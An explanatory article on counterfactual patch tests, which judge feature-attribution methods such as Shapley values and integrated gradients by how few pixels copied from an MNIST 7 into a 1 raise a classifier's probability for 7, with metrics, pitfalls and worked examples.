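# Counterfactual patch tests: judging feature attributions by how few pixel edits change a classifier's answer

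## What is a counterfactual patch test, and what question does it answer?

A counterfactual patch test compares methods that rank the pixels of an image by how much they matter to a classifier. It needs a handwritten 1, a handwritten 7, and a list of which pixels to copy first. The tester copies pixels from the 7 into the 1 in the order listed, and after each copy records the probability that the classifier gives to "7". The better the list, the fewer copies it takes for that probability to climb. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) named the test in *Aumann-SHAP* and ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to compare their own ranking method with older ones.

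### The classifier and the images

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which a computer represents as 784 numbers. An image classifier turns those numbers into ten probabilities, one for each digit, which add up to 1. Its answer is the digit with the highest probability. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell just by reading these learned numbers why a network classified a particular image as a 1.

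A feature attribution method gives each input feature, here each pixel, a score for its part in the output. A positive score means the pixel raised the output and a negative score means it lowered it, though some methods keep only the size of the score. Researchers usually colour the pixels by score to make a heatmap, or saliency map, but the patch test uses only the order of the scores.

A counterfactual image is an altered input for which the classifier gives a different answer. In the patch test, the counterfactual is a real image, the 7, which the classifier already assigns to the target class. The 7 is called the endpoint image, and the 1 is called the start image. Many pixels are black in both images, so copying them would do nothing. The tester therefore ranks only the changed pixels, which are those whose values differ between the two images by more than a set threshold.

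Partway through the copying, the picture is a hybrid image, with some pixels from the 7 and the rest from the 1. If *S* is the set of pixels copied so far, *x*⁰ the start image and *x*¹ the endpoint, then pixel *i* of the hybrid is

$$x_i^S = \begin{cases} x_i^1 & \text{if } i \in S \\ x_i^0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid is the 1 when *S* is empty and the 7 when *S* contains every changed pixel, apart from differences too small to pass the threshold.

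### Two ways of scoring pixels

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across every possible order in which the pixels can be copied. Suppose only two pixels differ, A and B, and the classifier's probability for 7 is 0.05 with neither copied, 0.25 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.85 with both. If A goes first, A adds 0.20 and B then adds 0.60. If B goes first, B adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.70. The average for A is (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45, and for B it is (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35. The two scores add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85.

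A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.50, which is most of the rise, appears only when both are in place. The Shapley value splits this joint part evenly, 0.25 to each. Belahcen and Mussard object to the even split, and their method divides the joint part according to how it builds up as the pixels change by small steps. Exact calculation is infeasible for real images, since a hundred changed pixels give 2¹⁰⁰ hybrids, so they estimate the values by sampling random orders of the pixel changes.

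Integrated gradients, the other method that matters here, also works by small steps. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter. The method moves every pixel together, in a straight line, from a reference image *x*′ to the image *x*, collects each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. As Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, with *F* for the classifier's output,

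$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

These scores also add up to the full change, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). The reference *x*′ is often a black image, but a user who wants to explain the change from a 1 to a 7 can use an image of the 1 as *x*′ and an image of the 7 as *x*.

The two methods can disagree about the order even in the two-pixel case. Let *a* and *b* run from 0 (the pixel's value in the 1) to 1 (its value in the 7), and let the classifier's probability for 7 be 0.05 + 0.20*a* + 0.10*b* + 0.50*ab*². When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, this gives exactly the probabilities above, so the Shapley values are still 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. Integrated gradients also uses the intermediate greys, where the square on *b* matters, and gives about 0.37 for A and 0.43 for B, so B ranks first. The Shapley order would do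 better in a patch test on this pair, because copying A first raises the probability to 0.25, while copying B first raises it only to 0.15.

### Why the scores need testing

Both pairs of scores add up correctly and each follows from a sensible definition, so theory alone does not settle which to use. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

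There is also usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this as a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model behaves, but they would need to know that to check the explanation.

Looking at a heatmap is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using the classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A map can therefore trace the object neatly while carrying little information about the model.

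An odd-looking map is harder to judge, because the oddity may lie in the classifier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, give a case where they could find out. A network labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, and most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Perhaps the network really did rely on the background. They blacked those areas out and ran the image again, and the score went up slightly, to 0.9966. So the fault was in the map. (By "counterfactuals" they mean dimmed copies of the same photograph, with no second class involved.)

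Comparing attributions with regions that people have marked by hand has the same weakness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, note that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A method that correctly highlights the road would score lower because the road is outside the region marked as the car.

### From erasing pixels to copying them

The blacked-out camera photograph is a one-off version of a test that others had already made systematic. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced pixel flipping in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They rescaled MNIST so that pixel values ran from −1 to 1, then flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1, which turns ink into blank paper and blank paper into ink. The network's output for the true digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first,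 but slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero.

They also tried flipping towards a particular wrong digit, starting with the pixels that counted most against it, which is close to the patch test. When they pushed 3s towards 8, the network classified them as 8s at one stage. When they pushed 4s towards 9, the images turned into what the paper calls "a noisy blob on top of a stick", and the output for 9 rose only moderately. A flip can change a pixel to only one other value, and a series of flips is not guaranteed to produce a proper digit.

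Pixels in colour photographs have no obvious opposite, so in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, a hundred squares per image, and measured the average drop in the classifier's score. They also compared each method with a random order. On one of their three photograph collections, ranking by gradients did worse than random.

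Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into a pair of curves that are still widely used. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to a constant value, most important first, and plot the falling probability of the original class. A small area under the curve is good. For the insertion curve, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the sharp pixels in the same order, and here a large area is good. Insertion is formally very close to a patch test that starts from the blurred copy and ends at the original photograph. The difference is that the edits to a start image such as a 1 have to overturn a confident classification, while a blurred image belongs to no particular class.

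Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, chose which pixels to erase using scores for both the original class and a target class. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, they subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for 8, and erased up to 157 pixels (a fifth of the image) with the largest positive differences. They measured how far this shifted the classifier's output from 8 toward the target digit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reused the 8-to-3 task to compare estimates of Shapley values. Erasing pixels works for this task because a 3 is roughly an 8 with some strokes missing. It can't turn a 1 into a 7, because that requires adding a bar.

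Copying from a second image adds the missing bar. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) replaced the network's internal features for regions of one image with those for regions of an image from another class until the answer changed. They searched directly for the most effective replacements. In the patch test, an attribution method sets the order of replacements in advance, and the copying shows how good that order was.

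### A different question

Deletion tests are suited to finding which pixels support the classifier's answer. Copying pixels from an image of a 7 instead tests which changes make the classifier answer 7. Belahcen and Mussard draw the same distinction between asking why a model gave its prediction and asking "how to change inputs" to get another one.

Ordinary and counterfactual attributions can pick out quite different features. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a crested auklet, a seabird. An ordinary attribution might pick out its crown, slender neck and coloured beak. If the alternative is a red-faced cormorant, the beak is the useful feature to highlight, because the two birds share many of the others. The choice of alternative also matters. When the researchers replaced the image of the alternative with another of the same species, the most telling location in the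 original photograph stayed the same 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the species.

Similarly for digits, according to *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), the top bar and the width or angle of a 7 distinguish it from a 1. The bar helps much less in distinguishing a 7 from all nine other digits, since several of those have strokes in the same place. In that case, the important pixels lay around the digit's general outline. Two attribution methods run for comparison gave roughly the same map in both cases.

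A method can therefore do well on one question and badly on the other, and the formula for integrated gradients shows one way this happens. If *x* is the 1 and *x*′ is a black image, every black pixel of the 1 has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and scores exactly zero. This does no harm in a deletion test that paints pixels black, because only the inked pixels can change. But it makes the method fail in a patch test, because the bar of the 7 falls on pixels that are black in the 1, and all the black pixels tie at zero. Using the 7 as *x* and the 1 as *x*′ removes the problem.

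A pixel that strongly favours 8 and a pixel that strongly opposes it are both important, so an attribution method that drops signs ranks them together. Turning the 8 into a 3 requires telling them apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, measured the effect of dropping signs on MNIST with FullGrad, their method for combining gradients at the pixels with gradients from inside the network. They ran it with and without signs on the 8-to-3 erasing task and on a removal test, which blacks out the *least* important pixels and in which a method scores well if the output barely changes.

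| Ranking | Erasing, 8 to 3: gain in log-odds (higher is better) | Removing unimportant pixels: fractional change in output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.00 |
| FullGrad, signs dropped | 8.26 | 0.06 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 |

Log-odds here means the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities, and the removal figures are for a removal fraction of 0.5. Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from last to first among the attribution methods on the erasing task but worsened its result on the removal test. Integrated gradients ranked first on the removal test and third on the erasing task. The erasing averages have standard deviations of about 18 to 21, far larger than the gaps between methods, so the exact order in that column deserves little weight. Srinivas and Fleuret advise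 users to choose how to treat signs based on which test matters for their application.

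## How is the test run, and what do its scores measure?

The classifier stays fixed throughout a patch test. For one pair of images, the tester works as follows.

1. Choose a start image that the classifier assigns to one class and an endpoint image that it assigns to the target class.
2. List the changed pixels and count them. Call the count *N*. With a threshold of 0.05, Belahcen and Mussard found 109 changed pixels between their 1 and their 7.
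3. Score the changed pixels with an attribution method and sort them, highest score first.
4. Run the classifier on the unedited start image and record the probability of the target class. This is the point for *K* = 0.
5. Copy the top-ranked pixel from the endpoint, run the classifier again and record the new probability. Leave that pixel in place, copy the next one, and carry on until all *N* are in.
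6. Return to step 3 with the next attribution method, keeping the same two images and the same list of changed pixels.

If *S*ₖ stands for the top *K* pixels and *g* for the classifier's probability for the target class, the budget curve is

$$p_K = g\big(x^{S_K}\big), \qquad K = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

Testing each ranking takes *N* + 1 runs of the classifier, or 110 for a pair with 109 changed pixels. Every curve starts at *p*₀, before any pixel is edited, and ends at *p*ₙ, after all of them are. The rankings differ only in the order of the edits, so any gap between two curves comes from that order. For the random ranking, Belahcen and Mussard averaged over 200 shuffles.

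### Turning scores into an order

Sorting pixels from highest to lowest score puts those with negative scores last. This suits the test, because copying them tends to lower the target probability. A curve can therefore rise above *p*ₙ and then fall as the pixels with negative scores are copied.

Some perturbation tests ignore the signs of attribution scores. In *MambaLIFT*, which presents an attribution method for the VMamba family of image classifiers, Kakati and Puhan (2026) rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores before erasing them. In a patch test, using that rule would mean copying some of the most harmful pixels first.

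The sign of a score also depends on which output the method explains. A network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise the logit of a class and still lower its probability, if it raises the logits of other classes by more. Suppose the classes 7 and 9 have equal logits and a probability of 0.50 each. Copying a pixel that adds 1 to the logit for 7 and 2 to the logit for 9 lowers the probability of 7 to 0.27. The test would copy this pixel early for a method that explains the logit for 7, but late for a method that explains the probability. The tester should therefore have every method explain the quantity that the test records.

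The test also needs a rule for ties, such as those among the many pixels that integrated gradients scores as zero when its reference is black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) breaks ties in row-major order, left to right along each row, starting from the top. That would be a bad choice for turning a 1 into a 7. The bar of the 7 lies near the top, so a method that gave every pixel the same score would copy the bar early and seem informative. Shuffling the tied pixels and averaging over several shuffles puts such a method level with the random ranking, as it should.

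*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) breaks ties at random for a similar reason in the Pointing Game, a different test that counts a hit when the top-ranked pixel lies inside a region people have marked. If a hit by any tied pixel counted, a uniform map would get a perfect score.

### K@τ and the area under the curve

Let *B* be the largest budget on the plot, which equals *N* if the tester copies everything. The two summary numbers are

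$$K@\tau = \min\{K \in \{0,\dots,B\} : p_K \ge \tau\}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{K=1}^{B}\frac{p_{K-1}+p_K}{2}.$$

K@τ is the number of edits at which the curve first reaches the target τ, so lower is better. AUC is the area under the curve, computed with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A higher AUC is better.

Take a pair of images with only five changed pixels, and two rankings of them, P and Q.

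| | K = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 7, ranking P | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Probability of 7, ranking Q | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Ranking P has K@0.5 = 2 and K@0.9 = 4. Its AUC is (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.48 + 0.92 + 0.485) / 5 = 0.509, where the first and last terms are probabilities that have already been halved. Ranking Q has K@0.5 = 3, K@0.9 = 3 and an AUC of 0.567.

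People who benchmark optimisation algorithms read their curves in the same two ways, which *COCO*, a guide to such benchmarks (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), calls fixed-target and fixed-budget. A fixed-target reading measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a set level, shown as a horizontal line on the plot, while a fixed-budget reading measures how far it has got after a set time, shown as a vertical line. K@τ is a fixed-target measure, and AUC averages the fixed-budget readings over all budgets. Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the results have a plain meaning. It is easy to understand "three edits instead of four", but hard to say what an extra 0.058 of AUC means.

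The two numbers are related, though. If the curve never falls, a thin horizontal strip of the region above it at height τ is about K@τ long, counting K@τ as *B* for unreached targets. The AUC is therefore roughly 1 − (average K@τ)/*B*, where the average covers all targets from 0 to 1, including thresholds that nobody would choose to report.

### Dependence on the threshold

Ranking P wins at τ = 0.5 but loses at τ = 0.9. Small changes in τ can also matter. For P, K@0.55 is 2 and K@0.56 is 4. The result at a single threshold is weak evidence for ranking two methods, unless there was a reason to choose that threshold before seeing the curves.

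One reason to choose 0.5 is that a class with more than half of the probability must be the classifier's answer. But the answer may switch earlier. With ten digits, a probability of 0.40 for 7 is enough if no other digit reaches 0.40. Some measures instead count edits until the answer switches. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes one called Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports the average fraction of a text that must be removed to change the decision. On one dataset, a change to the model cut that fraction from 0.77 to 0.34.

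### Curves that fall back

Ranking P reaches 0.55 at its second edit and drops to 0.48 at its third. Its K@0.5 is still 2, because only the first crossing counts. The curve stays above 0.5 from K = 4 onward.

Edits in a patch test accumulate, so a bad edit can undo earlier progress. The third pixel copied, for example, may well have a positive Shapley value and still do harm, because that value is an average over all orders of copying and the test uses only one. This problem hardly arises in optimisation, where Hansen and colleagues usually score an algorithm by the best solution it has found so far, so a later bad guess can't worsen the score.

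The remedy is to report a lasting version next to the usual one:

$$K^{\text{last}}@\tau = \min\{K : p_J \ge \tau \ \text{for all } J = K, \dots, B\}.$$

For τ = 0.5, this gives 4 for P and 3 for Q, which reverses the order of the two rankings. A large gap between the first and the lasting crossing is a reason to look at the hybrid images.

### Where the plot stops

If the tester stops plotting at K = 3, P's AUC is 0.30 instead of 0.509, although the classifier, images and ranking are the same. The stopping point can also change which ranking wins. Up to K = 2, P is ahead with 0.19 to Q's 0.14, but Q is ahead over the full budget.

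On longer curves, the stopping point mostly changes the size of the gaps between AUCs. For example, the probability might jump from 0 to 1 at the 4th edit under one ranking of 109 pixels and at the 14th under another. Their AUCs are 0.97 and 0.88 over all 109 edits, but 0.83 and 0.33 if the plot stops at K = 20.

Stopping the test early can be reasonable, for example because running a large network thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) integrates its deletion curve only up to 90% of the pixels, and it states this limit so readers can allow for it.

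Belahcen and Mussard do not state a limit on K, but it can be estimated from their results. The probability for their magnitude ranking reaches 0.9 at K = 21. If it then stayed above 0.9 up to K = 109, that stretch alone would add at least 0.9 × 88 / 109 = 0.73 to the AUC, but they report a total of 0.58. Either the probability fell back for a long stretch, or the plot ended well before 109. The second explanation is more likely, because a plot ending near K = 40 would fit both this AUC and those of their Shapley-based rankings. The limit may not affect the order of the methods, but these AUCs should not be compared with those from another experiment until it is known.

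The spacing of the points along the curve also matters. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses 100 steps on images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 500 pixels per step, so a flip after 20 pixels and a flip after 400 would look the same. The problem is worse for the very large images in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, where the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the picture, so a deletion curve with equal steps removes all of it in the first step. The paper therefore adds a deletion curve with a logarithmic scale, which shows the early edits in more detail. MNIST images are small enough to copy one pixel at a time.

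### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Probabilities flatten out at both ends of their range. In ranking P, the first edit raises the probability by 0.08 and the fourth raises it by 0.44, over five times as much. Much of that difference comes from where on the scale each edit happened. Log-odds remove the flattening:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, the first edit adds 1.69 and the fourth adds 2.52. The last edit adds 1.03, although it raises the probability only from 0.92 to 0.97.

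Once a network is nearly certain, a computer may round its probability to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) avoids this by computing the log-odds of class *c* directly from the logits *z*:

$$\text{logit}(p_c) = z_c - \log\sum_{i \ne c} e^{z_i}.$$

The choice of scale changes AUC but not K@τ, because a probability of 0.5 is a log-odds of 0 and a curve crosses both at the same edit. Hansen and colleagues list this as an advantage of fixed targets, since any rescaling that preserves order only moves the horizontal target line. A fixed-budget measure has to be recalculated, and a different attribution method may then score best.

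Researchers disagree about which scale is best for such tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to overwriting a network's internal values, prefer measures that are linear in the logits because probabilities saturate. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) recommends probabilities or accuracy over logits. It argues that the change in one class's logit measures how much more or less typical of that class the edited image has become, under a model of images implicit in the classifier. That logit can rise while a rival class's logit rises even more.

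Log-odds partly avoid the objection, because the formula subtracts a term for the rival classes. But their scale has no upper limit, so a probability of 0.999999 counts as 13.8, and a few extremely confident hybrids can dominate an average. For a patch test, it seems sensible to compute the main AUC from probabilities, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and to plot the log-odds as well when the probability curves crowd together near 1.

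### Averaging over many images

One pair of images is weak evidence about a method in general, so a tester will want to average over many pairs. The averaged K@τ can depend heavily on whether the tester averages the curves or the flip points, and on small changes in τ. Suppose the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at K = 2 on one pair and at K = 20 on another. The average curve is 0 up to K = 1, 0.5 from K = 2 to K = 19, and 1 from K = 20. With τ = 0.5, the average curve gives a K@τ of 2, while the average of the two flip points is 11. With τ = 0.51, the average curve gives 20.

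Neither pair has a plateau at 0.5, so the average curve shows a gradual change that happened in neither. Psychologists met the same problem with learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's early warning that an average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. When learners discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average curve is smooth because it mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about animal experiments, where group averages hide how quickly many individuals go from novice to expert.

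The tester should therefore find K@τ for each pair before summarising, and preferably show the spread. The same applies to the random ranking, since each shuffle has its own K@τ. The order matters less for AUC, because the average of the areas equals the area under the average curve as long as all pairs use the same budgets. Pairs with different numbers of changed pixels don't meet that condition. Ten edits cover a fifth of the changed pixels in a pair with 50 and a fifteenth in a pair with 150, so the tester has to decide whether the horizontal axis shows a count or a fraction, and report the choice.

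### Targets that are never reached

If the plot stops at K = 40 and a ranking has not reached 0.9, the tester still knows that its K@0.9 is more than 40. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Belahcen and Mussard put dashes in their table for the random ranking's K@τ values.

Leaving out the pairs where a method misses the target rewards failure. If method X reaches the target at 5, 6 and 7 edits on three pairs and misses it on a fourth, while method Y reaches it at 8, 9, 10 and 30, the average over successes is 6 for X and 14.25 for Y. X's average is lower partly because it excludes the hardest pair, where X failed. *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020) makes the general point that averaging only the observed times is not a consistent, unbiased way to estimate the true mean.

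The usual fix in optimisation is the expected running time. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) defines it, for *r* runs of which *s* succeed, as

$$\text{ERT} = \frac{r-s}{s}\,B + \text{(average time of the successful runs)}.$$

Method X would get 40/3 + 6 = 19.3, which is worse than Y's 14.25. The formula counts the full budget for every failed run, on the assumption that the user would start again and might succeed next time. That assumption doesn't fit patch tests very well, because rerunning a fixed ranking of a fixed pair always gives the same curve.

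One way to avoid the assumption is to report the share of pairs that have reached the target by each budget. At K = 7 the share is 75% for X and zero for Y, and at K = 40 it is 75% for X and 100% for Y. A median also works if more than half of the pairs succeed, because the failures then lie above it and their exact values don't affect it.

When a ranking misses the target τ, the tester can often keep patching. Hansen and colleagues suggest running an algorithm for longer when it misses the target, with no guarantee of success. In a patch test, continuing is guaranteed to work if the fully patched image reaches τ, because every ranking ends at that image. If the classifier gives that image only 0.85, a target of 0.9 may be out of reach for all rankings, and the tester should choose another pair or a lower target before comparing methods.

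### Comparing methods on the same images

Some pairs are easy for every method. A 1 with a slight hook at the top may need three edits and a plain vertical stroke fifteen. This variation can hide the differences between methods, so it is better to subtract one method's result from the other's on each pair and then average the differences.

Kakati and Puhan's experiment shows how much it helps to compare methods photograph by photograph. They used several attribution methods to rank the pixels in the same 1,000 photographs, then erased pixels in order of rank. Their score was the area under the logit curve when the lowest-ranked pixels were erased first, minus the area when the highest-ranked were erased first. On the larger of their two networks, MambaLIFT averaged 3.81 and an older method, MambaLRP, averaged 3.72. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 3.71 to 3.91 and 3.62 to 3.81.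 But the interval for the average difference per photograph was 0.03 to 0.16, which excludes zero.

The researchers also decided in advance to count any difference of up to 0.10 in either direction as no difference. When they replaced erased pixels with a blurred copy instead of the average colour, the interval for the difference on the same network became −0.03 to 0.09. Because this interval fell within the margin, they reported the two methods as equivalent in that case. Without such a margin, a researcher can say only that a test failed to find a difference.

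Pairwise comparison also works for most censored results. In the example above, method X had not reached the target by K = 40 on the fourth pair, while Y had reached it at 30, so Y wins that pair whatever X's true figure is. Only pairs on which both methods miss the target remain undecided.

### Comparing scores between images and models

An AUC of 0.6 may be excellent on one pair of images and mediocre on another. If the classifier gives the endpoint a probability of only 0.65, few rankings can score much above 0.6. Subtracting *p*₀ from the AUC and dividing by *p*ₙ − *p*₀ partly corrects for such differences between pairs, and turns ranking P's 0.509 into 0.515. But the best possible ranking can still score higher on one pair than on another with the same *p*₀ and *p*ₙ.

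Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied this problem for text classifiers. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average change in the output as features disappear one by one:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } i \text{ features})\big].$$

They start with two models simple enough that the correct attribution is known. Each model computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one input.

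The best possible AOPC also depends on how a model combines its inputs. One of their models needs both of two inputs (an AND), and another needs only one of the two (an OR). The best possible AOPC is 0.925 for the AND model, whose output drops sharply once either input is removed, and 0.6 for the OR model. A patch test adds features instead of removing them, and a short calculation with the same two models shows that this swaps the limits, to 0.6 for AND and 0.925 for OR. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar asymmetry inside networks, where restoring one of two components that feed an AND has no effect but breaking either one does. A classifier that needs the whole bar before it answers 7 will therefore have a budget curve that rises late under any ranking.

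The normalised score places the result between the worst and the best that any order could achieve:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

Both weighted-sum models now score 1. Finding the limits exactly requires trying all *N*! orders, and Edin and colleagues did this only for texts with up to 12 features. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step.

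They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising changed the order of the models considerably. When the most important words were removed first, Kendall's rank correlation between the orders before and after normalising (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. For the order of attribution methods within a model, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

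This is fairly reassuring for patch tests that compare methods on a single classifier. Edin and colleagues say normalising is unnecessary when only the order of methods within one model matters, though they add that they didn't cover enough cases to rule out exceptions. Normalising can't change the order within a single pair of images, because it subtracts one number from every method's score and divides the result by another. It can change the order when scores are averaged over many pairs, because pairs with a wide range between the worst and best scores carry more weight in a raw average.

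The normalised score is worth the extra computation for anyone who wants to compare two classifiers or to say that an AUC is high in absolute terms. Beam search needs about *BN*² runs of the model, where *B* here is the number of partial orders it keeps. A *B* of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets. At that value, 109 changed pixels would take about 59,000 runs, which is manageable for a digit classifier. The fifth dataset, of news articles, needed a *B* of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there have an effect only when several are removed together, so a narrow search misses the best orders. They also expect measures that count edits until the decision flips to share the original score's flaw, since a model that relies on few features flips after few edits however good the explanation is. K@τ is such a measure, and a lower K@0.5 on one classifier than on another does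 not show that the attribution method explains that classifier better.

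## What did the MNIST experiment find?

Belahcen and Mussard ran their patch test, published in March 2026, on a single pair of digits. With their own ranking, four edits raised the classifier's probability for 7 to one half. Two other rankings from game theory took five edits, and copying the pixels that change most took fourteen. The three game-theory rankings differ by at most one edit, so another pair of digits or another run of the random sampling could change their order.

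### One 1 and one 7

Belahcen and Mussard trained a ResNet-18 classifier, a standard image network with 18 layers, on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. It classified 99.72% of the 10,000 test images correctly and got 28 wrong. The 109 changed pixels in their pair of digits cover about 14% of the grid. Their vertical axis shows the classifier's probability that this one image is a 7, though they sometimes call it "accuracy".

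Their heatmaps for the pair look sensible. High positive scores lie on the top bar of the 7 and the hook at its upper right. Negative scores lie on pixels that preserve the upright stroke of the 1 or that add ink where a typical 7 has none.

### The four rankings

The simplest ranking, the magnitude ranking, orders pixels by how much their brightness changes, largest first, without running the classifier. A pixel in the stem of the 7 therefore ranks the same as a pixel in the bar if both go from black to white.

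The other three rankings all use the classifier's response to hybrid images. They differ in how they divide the effects that appear only when several pixels change together. For a set *u* containing |*u*| changed pixels, this joint part is

$$\phi_u = \sum_{T \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|T|}\, g\big(x^T\big).$$

If *u* is a single pixel, the formula gives the rise from copying that pixel alone into the start image. For pixels A and B in the first section's example, it gives 0.85 − 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50, as before. The joint parts of all the sets add up to the total rise from the 1 to the 7.

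**Equal-split Shapley** is the ordinary Shapley value, which divides each joint part evenly. Belahcen and Mussard take this version from Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, and use it as their main comparison.

**Micro-game Shapley**, the paper's own rule, breaks each pixel's change into ten small steps and treats each step as a separate player in the game. With 109 pixels there are 1,090 steps, which the computer shuffles and applies one at a time. A pixel's score is the sum of its ten steps' average effects.

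Belahcen and Mussard illustrate the difference with the function *x*₁·*x*₂², where both inputs go from 0 to 1. Changing only one input leaves the output at 0, so the whole rise is joint, and equal-split Shapley gives each input 1/2. Now let each input move in *m* steps. A step of *x*₁ adds (1/*m*)(*q*/*m*)², where *q* is the number of steps that *x*₂ has already taken. In a random shuffle, *q* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *m*, so the total for *x*₁ is

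$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{q=0}^{m}\left(\frac{q}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

One step gives each input 1/2, the same as equal-split. Ten steps give 0.35 to *x*₁ and 0.65 to *x*₂. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach the 1/3 and 2/3 that integrated gradients gives. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), integrated gradients always splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰·*x*₂, it gives 100/101 of the credit to *x*₁.

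That division may well be fairer, but a patch test copies whole pixels. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were pixels, the output would stay at 0 until both were copied, whichever went first. An uneven split can even make the result worse. In the first section's two-pixel example, ten steps give A 0.375 and B 0.425, so the micro-game rule copies B first and, like integrated gradients, gets a lower curve than equal-split Shapley.

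Integrated gradients and the Shapley value sometimes agree. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that they coincide for multilinear functions, in which the output changes along a straight line when one input moves and the others stay fixed. They also coincide for smooth functions that add up a separate effect for each input. They can differ when the inputs interact and the output curves as an input changes, as it does with *x*₂².

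The disagreement can be sizeable on real data. In a loan-application example, Belahcen and Mussard found a joint part of 0.132 for two features, one about the applicant's checking account and one about credit history. Equal-split Shapley gave each feature 0.066, while the micro-game rule, with five steps per feature, gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to the credit history. But both features are coded as 0 or 1, so the intermediate steps gave the classifiers values such as 0.4, which no applicant has.

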